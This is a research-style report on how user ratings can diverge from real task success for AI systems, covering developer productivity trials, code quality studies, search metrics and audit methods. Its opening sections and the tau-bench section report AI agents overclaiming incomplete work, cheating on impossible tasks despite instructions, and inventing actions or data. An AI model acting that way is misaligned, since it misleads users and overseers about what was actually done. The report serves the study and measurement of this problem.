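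OpenAI's GPT-5 card gives an explanation close to Greenblatt's, attributing false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by giving models impossible tasks in training and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but in OverclaimBench they were misleading in 93.6% of incomplete runs. The training may have been too narrow to carry over to file reviews, or something other than the graders may be responsible. Smyth and colleagues didn't test o3, so their results can't show whether the change helped.

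Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less well aligned than Anthropic's system cards had suggested, and attributes part of the difference to using them on unusual tasks. The system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, described it as the company's best-aligned model "on essentially every dimension we can measure". The model still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, about as often as earlier models.

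Greenblatt argues that comparisons between models can mislead if the tests stay the same. Agents misreport their work most often on tasks near the limit of their ability, and a fixed set of tasks gets easier as models improve. A new model could therefore score better in its system card while people who give it harder work see as many false reports as before.

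## Developers' sense of productivity and measured results

An agent can report its work accurately and still slow the developer down, for example if its code needs so many corrections that writing it by hand would have been quicker. Developers can't easily tell when this happens, because they rarely do the same task twice. Someone who spends two hours on a task with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how accurate such guesses are.

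### An experiment with early-2025 tools

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers chose 246 tasks from these projects, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

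Becker and colleagues asked the developers beforehand how much AI would help, and asked again once they had finished.

| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought they took about 80 minutes with it, but they took about 119. Their estimate of the time AI saved had fallen only from 24% to 20%, even though they had recorded their times on tasks with and without AI.

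The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from +2% to +39%, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. But even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving, so the evidence that these developers misjudged the effect is stronger than the evidence about how much AI slowed them down.

The developers knew their projects very well, which probably left less for AI to add. They had only moderate experience with AI tools, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes part of their misjudgement to that inexperience. The slowdown was measured with the tools of February to June 2025, and developers now use much more capable agents.

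### A second experiment with missing tasks

METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and warned that the data were unreliable.

| Developers | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
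|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, later study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, later study | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR (2026) thinks AI probably did speed developers up more by early 2026, a view it bases mostly on what participants said in conversation.

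The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and halves the time for the other four, so it saves 20 hours out of 100. If the developer keeps three of those four out of the experiment, the experiment covers seven tasks, on which AI saves 5 hours out of 70. The measured saving falls from 20% to 7%.

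METR found other problems too. It had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken.

METR believes that the selection makes its figures a lower bound on the speed-up. This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will help with, which the first experiment gives reason to doubt. But TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. This suggests that developers could partly predict where AI would help, which supports METR's reading.

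Turning down paid work to keep using AI is strong evidence that developers value the tools, though they might value them for making work less tiring rather than faster.

The newest estimate comes from METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes (further trains) a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

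Everyone had the same task and access to AI, so nobody could hold back tasks or refuse to work without it. However, the design compares two models with each other, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with no AI. It also covers only one task.

### What developers report

Developers report large gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

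The two questions differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a data dashboard in ten minutes that would have taken five hours by hand. The researcher did that task 30 times as fast, but might never have done it without AI, and the project may hardly benefit.

METR suspects that even the answers about value are too high. Its own staff, who know about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

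Nobody knows how far off such answers are for current tools. As far as METR knows, the early-2025 experiment is the only one that compared developers' beliefs with measured results for the same people and the same quantity.

Developers can also like a tool that they believe saves them little time. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed engineers at the American bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The results cover 2,898 engineers who answered at least one of two questions, on satisfaction and time saved. 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, while about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. If both percentages applied to the same group, at least about 46% of that group would be satisfied and also report saving less than an hour a week.

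Among the 2,754 engineers who answered both questions, satisfaction correlated with reported time savings at 0.34. Nearly 400 were very satisfied although they reported saving only 30 minutes a week, and more than 100 reported saving at least two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied.

Both figures are self-reports, so the survey can't show how much time Copilot saved. Chen and colleagues wanted to use more objective measures, such as how often engineers accepted Copilot's suggestions, but couldn't get reliable data for everyone. In interviews with 11 employees, some valued the tool because they no longer had to interrupt colleagues or search websites for answers. But if the bank bought Copilot to save time, the 86% is little help in judging whether it worked.

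### More code and little more finished work

Companies often measure the effect of AI by how much code their developers add. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa used a standard economic model to estimate what this implies for research:

increase in research output = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

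If researchers used to spend half of their time coding, and AI sped up nothing else, eight times the code means 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the research output. This estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's first experiment, ten developers did some tasks with AI allowed and others without it, and they added 1.22 to 2.57 times as much code when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83, Kwa's rough central estimate of this difference, gives 4.4 times the code and about 2.1 times the research output.

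Researchers may also write code they don't much need because AI makes it easy or fun. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents increase research output by a factor of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree. In Anthropic's March 2026 survey of its staff, the median respondent reported four times as much output. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since respondents may have counted help with work other than coding.

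In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) looked at finished work in 718 companies, using records from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared changes in companies that adopted AI tools with those in companies that adopted them later or not at all. After companies adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of tasks that companies completed and put into use did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The researchers found no sign that tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a gain.

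Their explanation is that code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes similar data on 22,000 developers, in which individual gains persisted while review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster.

A developer in such a company may be right to feel faster. But the time saved in writing code is offset by extra work for a colleague, which a survey about the developer's own productivity doesn't measure.

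### Understanding the code an agent wrote

Developers who use AI to work faster may also understand their own code less well. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only general help and snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

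The students had 50 minutes and didn't know what would come next. They first answered 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a particular line changed. They then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help.

Students with the agent finished the first task faster and met more of its requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, which is a large difference by convention. They did only slightly better at adding features, even though they started from more complete programs. Among students whose first programs were equally complete, those who had used the agent did worse.

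The agent also hid differences in skill. Students who had scored low on a web programming test did about as well on the first task with the agent as those who had scored high, but they understood less of the result. A teacher or manager who saw only the finished program couldn't have told the two groups apart.

Students who used the agent rated their own understanding lower, and these ratings correlated with their test scores. They still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. Even students who had used the chatbot were more inclined to choose an agent for new tasks (3.9 out of 5) than the chatbot (2.7). One student rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

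The developers in METR's study were wrong about how much time they had saved, whereas these students knew what they were giving up and gave it little weight. Their choice may be sensible for a small game that nobody will maintain. The tradeoff matters more when someone has to fix the program later or notice that an agent has falsely reported finishing its work.

How students used the agent may have affected their scores. Those who approved its changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending the next prompt. These groups had only seven and six students, and the first group had also scored higher on the earlier test, so the gap may partly reflect skill. Balepur and colleagues used an agent built on GPT-4.1, which is far behind current models. A better agent might explain its work more clearly or leave the user with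 even less to do.

### What happens to code after developers accept it

If developers later undo or rework code they accepted, their approval may have been a mistake. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) collected 37,623 pull requests from public projects between December 2024 and July 2025, 33,596 written by five commercial agents and 4,027 by people. Kraishan followed for 90 days 26,283 pull requests that developers had merged, or accepted into the project. The table also shows how many of each group's pull requests developers merged.

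| Author | Median lines changed | Merged | Reverted within 90 days, among those merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 76% | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Devin | 61 | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 43% | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 59% | 10.5% |

Developers reverted (undid) Codex's changes about half as often as changes written by people, and Devin's somewhat more often than people's. Revert rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the rate for people.

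Kraishan also measured maintenance by counting later commits (saved changes) to the file that each pull request had changed most:

maintenance per line = 100 × later commits / lines changed

By this measure, no agent's code needed more maintenance than code written by people, and Claude Code's needed far less, with a median of 0.5 compared with 5.3. But the measure divides the number of later commits by the size of the pull request, which could explain nearly all of that difference. If a typical human change of 52 lines and a typical Claude Code change of 495 lines each led to three later commits, their scores would be 5.8 and 0.6. Without dividing by size, Claude Code's changes led to negligibly fewer later commits than people's.

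The comparison has other weaknesses. People choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may choose simple ones. All the human pull requests came from 810 projects where agents also worked, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests did. The low revert rate for Codex may therefore partly reflect where developers used it. Kraishan identified reverts from commit messages, which misses code that someone rewrote without mentioning it there.

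Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in a controlled experiment, reported in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They took tasks from four coding benchmarks and removed the bodies of the functions that each task would change. An agent rewrote the missing code, and the researchers kept only versions that passed the existing tests. This gave them two working versions of each program, one with the original human code and one with the agent's. An agent then attempted the benchmark task on both.

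The table shows how the success rate changed, in percentage points, when the agent built on agent code instead of human code.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

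Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Some of these differences mean little by themselves. The FeatBench figures, for example, are based on 16 tasks, so a difference of 6.2 points is a single task. The combined results are more convincing. In 454 cases the agent succeeded on only one of the two versions, and in 64% of those it succeeded on the human-written one.

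The average drop was about 4 points for fixing bugs and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Standard measures of complexity mostly failed to predict when agent code would cause trouble. Subtle differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors.

Both studies could be right, because they measured different things. Kraishan counted how often people came back to a piece of code, while Patel and colleagues tested whether an agent could build on it. Code that nobody tries to extend within 90 days scores well on Kraishan's measure even if it would be hard to extend.

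The code had also gone through different checks. Kraishan followed only merged changes, and developers had left about half of Devin's and Copilot's pull requests unmerged. In the experiment, code only had to pass tests, so some of it might not have survived a review. Patel and colleagues also gave people and agents the same starting task, so their results, unlike Kraishan's, don't depend on which jobs people hand to agents.

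Only agents did the follow-up work, so the experiment doesn't show that people find agent code harder to extend. The original human code was public, so the models may have seen it during training, which would make that version easier for them to work with.

### When maintainers are harder to please than the tests

An experienced reviewer might reject code that passes its tests but could cause trouble later. METR tested this with four maintainers from the open-source Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Maintainers decide what goes into a project. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from such projects. They didn't know who had written each patch. METR's main analysis used patches that had passed the benchmark's automated tests.

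The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree, or standards change. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. When patches that failed the tests were counted as rejected, the models' adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the automated tests.

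Here the approval signal was stricter than the automatic check. Whether the maintainers or the tests were closer to true task success depends on the reason for the rejection, which METR sorted into three main kinds:

- The patch didn't properly solve the problem, or had bugs.
- It broke other code.
- The code was of poor quality, for example too wordy or out of line with the project's conventions.

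In the first two cases, the maintainers found failures that the tests missed, so their judgement was the better measure of success. In the third case, the patch may have done what the issue asked, but whether it succeeded depends on whether the task included writing code the project could keep. GPT-5's patches had more quality problems than those from Anthropic's models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality.

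The maintainers' strictness about details can't explain the whole gap. METR also asked how close each patch was to being acceptable, and about 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every patch above that mark as a success, the models' scores were still about half their scores on the tests.

The agents had one attempt at each task, whereas human contributors usually get comments and try again. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and it thinks that better instructions or feedback could fix many of the problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally run, although METR told them that the patches had passed tests. They may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have made the AI patches look worse by comparison. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so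 current models might do better.

METR suggests that these results make the slowdown in its first experiment slightly less surprising. The best models of early 2025 could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without help. But the developers in the experiment were working on mature projects, where code that passes the tests may still need a lot of work before a maintainer accepts it.

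## Which measurement designs detect the gap

Researchers have measured the gap in very different ways, from checking a database after each chat to timing programmers with and without AI. A satisfaction survey is the cheapest option for an operator, but it can't detect the gap on its own.

### Why a bigger survey doesn't help

A satisfaction survey estimates the share of users who are satisfied. If a million randomly chosen users answer and 75% are satisfied, the margin of error is less than 0.1 percentage points. The share of those satisfied users whose task failed could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the survey doesn't measure task success.

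Knowing the total number of failures helps only a little. In the example of 200 chatbot conversations, with 150 satisfied users and 80 failed tasks, the share of satisfied users whose tasks failed could be anywhere from 20% to 53%. To narrow that range, someone has to match ratings with outcomes for the same conversations.

Asking "Was your problem solved?" isn't enough either, because customers can only report what they know. The passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot misinformed would probably have said yes on the day of the chat.

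Ratings are also scarce. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a coding assistant at Google whose users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down in about 2% of conversations. The researchers inferred satisfaction from the wording of developers' follow-up messages, which worked for about 67% of conversations. This leaves far fewer conversations without a satisfaction measure, but a developer who believes the assistant's false report will still write a contented message.

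### Seven designs compared

| Design | What it can reveal | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings paired with a verifiable outcome | How often satisfied users' tasks failed | Failures that leave no trace in the record | Building a reliable record |
| Planted defects | What share of known faults an agent or reviewer missed | How common such faults are in real work | Creating and testing each defect |
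| Deliberately degraded systems | Whether ratings fall when the service gets worse | The size of the gap in normal use | Worse service for some users, unless they are simulated |
| Audits of the agent's action record | False claims about work, and broken rules | Whether the work was any use | Reading long logs |
| Random assignment with measured results | What the system changed on average | Which individual users it failed | Many participants, some of whom must go without the system |
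| Untimed expert review | Errors that hurried raters overlook | Consequences that appear only later | Hours of skilled work |
| Delayed follow-up | Outcomes that users discover later | Outcomes they never discover | Waiting, and people who don't reply |

The first design measures the satisfied-but-failed rate most directly. The others are useful when no good record exists or when the operator has a different question. For example, nobody knows how many faults an ordinary set of files contains, so nobody can calculate what share a reviewer missed. OverclaimBench could calculate that share because it planted the faults.

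Operators can test ratings by degrading a system on purpose. If a chatbot gets much worse and its ratings barely move, they won't reveal an accidental fault either. GAUGE ran this test with simulated customers so that real ones didn't get bad service.

Random assignment can show that people are wrong about a tool's average effect, as it did in METR's first study of programmers. It becomes difficult once people refuse to work without the tool, as happened in METR's second study.

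Expert review is often the only option for work such as legal advice, whose quality can't be checked against a database. But experts disagree with each other. Evaluators can measure how strict the reviewers are by mixing previously accepted work into the sample, as METR did when maintainers reviewed AI-written code.

### Ratings given after the consequences are known

A delayed follow-up usually means waiting for a refund, a delivery or a job offer. Liang and colleagues shortened the wait to minutes by using pretend purchases. They randomly assigned each of 200 people to one of two shopping chatbots, both based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One was trained on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation, and the other on ratings they gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase.

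The experiment had five steps:

1. The participant saw a list of products with hidden features and received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution.
2. The participant could ask the chatbot about the feature and the price.
3. The participant decided whether to buy something, then rated the service from 1 to 5.
4. Buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, and participants gave a second rating. People who had bought nothing received no new information.
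5. Buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it, which gave the researchers a regret rate.

As in the earlier simulations, the purchase score is 1 for the cheapest suitable product, 0 for no purchase and −1 for an unsuitable product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
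| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings differ by 0.05 points, which could easily be chance with about 100 people per chatbot. An operator who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. The second ratings differ by more than a point and favour the chatbot whose customers made better purchases.

First ratings correlated with the purchase score for the chatbot trained on outcomes, but not significantly for the other chatbot. So how informative a survey is depends partly on the system that people are rating. If an operator finds that its survey tracks success and then trains a new version to score well on it, the survey may no longer track success for that version.

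Someone who rates a chatbot before the product arrives has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot's claims influence that guess, so training on immediate ratings can reward false claims. The second chatbot's training avoided this by simulating the outcome separately from the conversation. False claims could still persuade a customer to buy the wrong product, but they couldn't make it look suitable afterwards.

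The simulation didn't need to be very accurate. In tests with an older 7-billion-parameter model, the average purchase score was −0.71 after training on immediate ratings. It was 0.18 when a much larger model simulated the outcomes and 0.12 when the 7-billion-parameter model simulated them itself.

Liang and colleagues also derive how much a rater can miss by looking too early. They assume that each later step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, and that a step's value lies between r_min and r_max. If the rater sees the first N steps after the conversation, the error in comparing two systems is at most:

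γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and values between 0 and 1, the maximum error is 9 when N is 0, about 1.1 when N is 20, and about 0.05 when N is 50. An operator can therefore stop waiting once the remaining consequences are too small to matter, as long as the user can see the earlier ones.

That condition often fails. In one published example, a simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on outcomes recommended a $950 model without mentioning that a $770 model also had them. The customer bought the $950 model and would have learned that its racks were adjustable, but had no way to know about the wasted $180. The purchase scores 0.81 (770 divided by 950).

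The human study also had low stakes. Participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes and didn't spend their own money. Real buyers might question a chatbot more carefully, or be angrier when it turned out to be wrong.

### The Bing bug

Online companies can track behaviour for weeks without asking users for ratings. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug gave some users of Microsoft's Bing search engine very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had set long-term goals for its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a great success by the company's main measures.

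People searched more because the bad results made them try again. They also clicked on more advertisements, which looked more relevant next to those results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while, and then loses customers to competitors.

To find a better measure, they split the number of searches into three factors:

searches per month = users per month × sessions per user × searches per session

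A session starts with a search and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The factors have different meanings in an experiment:

- The company decides how many users get each version, so the number of users can't show which one is better.
- Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back more often.
- Searches per session should usually fall, because people who find an answer quickly don't need to search again. But the number also falls when people give up, so a decrease is good only if they completed their task.

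The total hides these differences. In this invented example, searches rise by 10% even though people come back less often:

| | Sessions per user | Searches per session | Searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 10 | 2.00 | 20 |
| Poor results | 9.8 | 2.25 | 22.05 |

Kohavi and colleagues don't report the separate factors for the buggy version. They made sessions per user a key metric for Bing's experiments and advised against judging a search experiment by the number of searches alone.

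In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) tracked searches per session and sessions per user for 47 days in early 2011, while giving about half of 2.2 million users an older, worse ranking algorithm. Searches per session rose by more than 2% on the first day. Sessions per user also rose for the first three days and then began to fall, but the drop didn't become statistically significant for almost two weeks. A company that stopped the experiment after three days would have seen both measures rise and might have released the worse algorithm.

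Song and colleagues counted a search as successful if the user clicked a result and stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds. This success rate fell as soon as the results got worse. Of their measures, it was the closest to the user's task, which suggests that an imperfect check on success can be a better early warning than waiting to see whether people come back.

The researchers then looked at about 5,000 users who first ran into badly degraded results after the third week. Their sessions fell by 5% in the first few days and by as much as 20% later. The share of their searches that led to a click dropped at first, then returned to nearly the comparison group's level. But these users had switched to easier searches, such as typing the name of a website they already knew. Such searches rose from about 40% of the total to as much as 64%. An operator who looked only at clicks would have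 thought the users had recovered.

### When a short-term measure can stand in for a long-term one

Waiting is expensive. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) notes that outcomes such as long-term retention may take 30 to 90 days to measure, while companies need to decide sooner. They therefore use a *surrogate*, a short-term measure that predicts the long-term one. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind the standard method:

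- *Surrogacy* means that once you know a user's short-term result, knowing which version they used tells you nothing more about their long-term result.
- *Comparability* means that the relationship between short-term and long-term results in past data also holds in the new experiment.

If A is the version, S the short-term result and Y the long-term result, surrogacy means that P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S). The number of searches probably does not meet this condition. Two people might each search 20 times, one out of curiosity and the other because a bug hid the answers. The second person is more likely to leave.

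Comparability can fail when an intervention directly changes the surrogate. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but it may no longer predict activity on day 60 in the same way.

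A strong correlation doesn't rule out either problem. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) points out that people with more free time both watch more on a streaming service and are more likely to keep their subscriptions. The two would correlate even if watching more had no effect on whether anyone stayed. The paper also describes how viewing can rise while retention falls. Here is an invented case with 1,000 subscribers, before and after a change to the service:

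| | 800 loyal subscribers | 200 wavering subscribers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours watched per week | 10 → 11 | 3 → 2.5 | 8.6 → 9.3 |
| Still subscribed after six months | 792 → 792 | 120 → 100 | 912 → 892 |

Both before and after the change, people who watch more are more likely to stay. Yet average viewing rises by 8% while the service loses 20 more subscribers, because the extra hours come from people who would have stayed anyway.

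How often this happens in practice is less clear. Sigerson and colleagues held a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs, and that publications exaggerate the problem because reversals are interesting. But Sigerson and colleagues also write that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies usually stop experiments with very large effects early, so the long experiments aren't typical.

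The exceptions are mostly in a few areas, including changes to content quality. Facebook reduced the role of quality signals, such as those against clickbait, in some users' feeds. After a month, those users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but rose above the comparison group's within three months. What attracts people differs most from what they value in these cases, so surrogates seem least reliable where an operator studying the gap needs them.

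A surrogate can also match the long-term result in most tests and still miss many improvements. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that a surrogate at Netflix led to the same statistical conclusion as the two-month result about 95% of the time. However, it detected only 65% of the improvements found in the two-month result, and 79% of the changes it flagged as improvements were improvements by that standard. Agreement can still be high because most changes have no clear effect. If 20 of 200 changes are improvements, a surrogate that detects 13 of them and wrongly flags 3 others makes only 10 mistakes, so it is right 95% of the time.

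Sigerson and colleagues conclude that companies need at least a few long experiments to check their surrogates. But the long-term outcome these experiments measure is usually continued use or revenue. People may keep using an assistant that has convinced them of something false, so a surrogate that predicts retention perfectly could still miss the gap between approval and success.

### When the outcome measure is wrong

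Outcome checks are sometimes wrong too, which can hide a gap or create a false one. A check that passes failed work makes the satisfied-but-failed rate look too low, while one that fails successful work counts some satisfied users as mistaken when they were right.

An agent can reach the right result by breaking the rules. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) studied three agents on τ-bench and used a judge model to check the full record of each conversation for six kinds of violation: breaking company policy, misstating the policy, claiming actions the agent hadn't taken, misreporting data, ignoring the customer's wishes, and leaving a question unanswered.

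| Agent | Retail tasks passed | Passed without a violation | Airline tasks passed | Passed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved a violation, depending on the agent and the type of task. Mistral-Large-3 completed more retail tasks than Kimi-K2-Thinking but did far fewer properly. Its violations included wrong refund calculations and invented flight details, which a customer could act on even though the database was correct.

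The researchers checked all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94%. They didn't check the other successes for violations the judge had missed, so the true number of successes with violations could be higher. But their rule treats a slightly wrong statement about policy as seriously as an unauthorised refund. An operator would probably want to separate the two before deciding that most of an agent's successes don't count.

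Software tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 didn't solve them consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", but the description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used a different name could fail.

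The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI had selected problems that a strong model often failed. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems or solutions in training, so a pass could partly reflect memory.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Weak tests were the fault human reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in OpenAI's automated review, so the results of even a careful audit depend on who does it.

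Simulated users are another source of error because they can change both whether the agent succeeds and how satisfied the user seems. When Zhou and colleagues had real people play the customers in τ-bench, the agent passed 63.6% of the tasks, but it passed as many as 77.8% with some of the more cooperative simulated customers. About 29% of real people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o. More capable models did not necessarily simulate customers more realistically.

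The error also varies by task and user group. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulations underestimated success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulations for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with real people to see whether the conclusions hold.

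### A minimal audit

An operator can estimate the gap without a benchmark or a long experiment by checking a random sample of real cases:

1. Write down what counts as success for the task, before looking at any ratings.
2. Draw a random sample of cases that users rated satisfactory, and another of cases they rated unsatisfactory.
3. Have a reviewer check each case against the best record available, without a time limit and without seeing the rating.
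4. Have a second reviewer independently check some of the cases, including ones that the first reviewer passed.
5. Calculate the failure rate in each sample, with its margin of error.

For a failure rate p in a sample of n cases, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 30% of the satisfied cases failed, the results are:

| Satisfied cases audited | Margin of error | Likely range | Reviewer time at 15 minutes per case |
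|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 7.3 points | 22.7% to 37.3% | 37.5 hours |
| 400 | 4.5 points | 25.5% to 34.5% | 100 hours |

The smaller audit is enough to show that the problem is serious. The larger one is more useful for detecting change, but even with 400 cases before and 400 after, an operator could not reliably distinguish a drop from 30% to 25% from random variation. The total number of chats barely matters unless the sample is a large share of them, so a company with a million chats needs to audit about as many as one with 10,000.

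Auditing cases from dissatisfied users shows whether the ratings are informative. Suppose the reviewer also audits 150 of these cases and finds that 45% failed, compared with 30% for satisfied users. The 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so tasks probably do fail more often for dissatisfied users. If 75% of all raters are satisfied, the overall failure rate among rated cases is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 45%, or about 34%. A good rating then lowers the estimated risk of failure only from 34% to 30%.

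If 2% of users leave ratings, these results apply only to that 2%. The operator should also audit some unrated cases, since the failure rate may be different for users who don't leave ratings.

The margin of error covers only chance in the sampling, not mistakes by the reviewer. If the reviewer wrongly fails a share a of successful cases and wrongly passes a share b of failed ones, the corrected rate is:

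(observed rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

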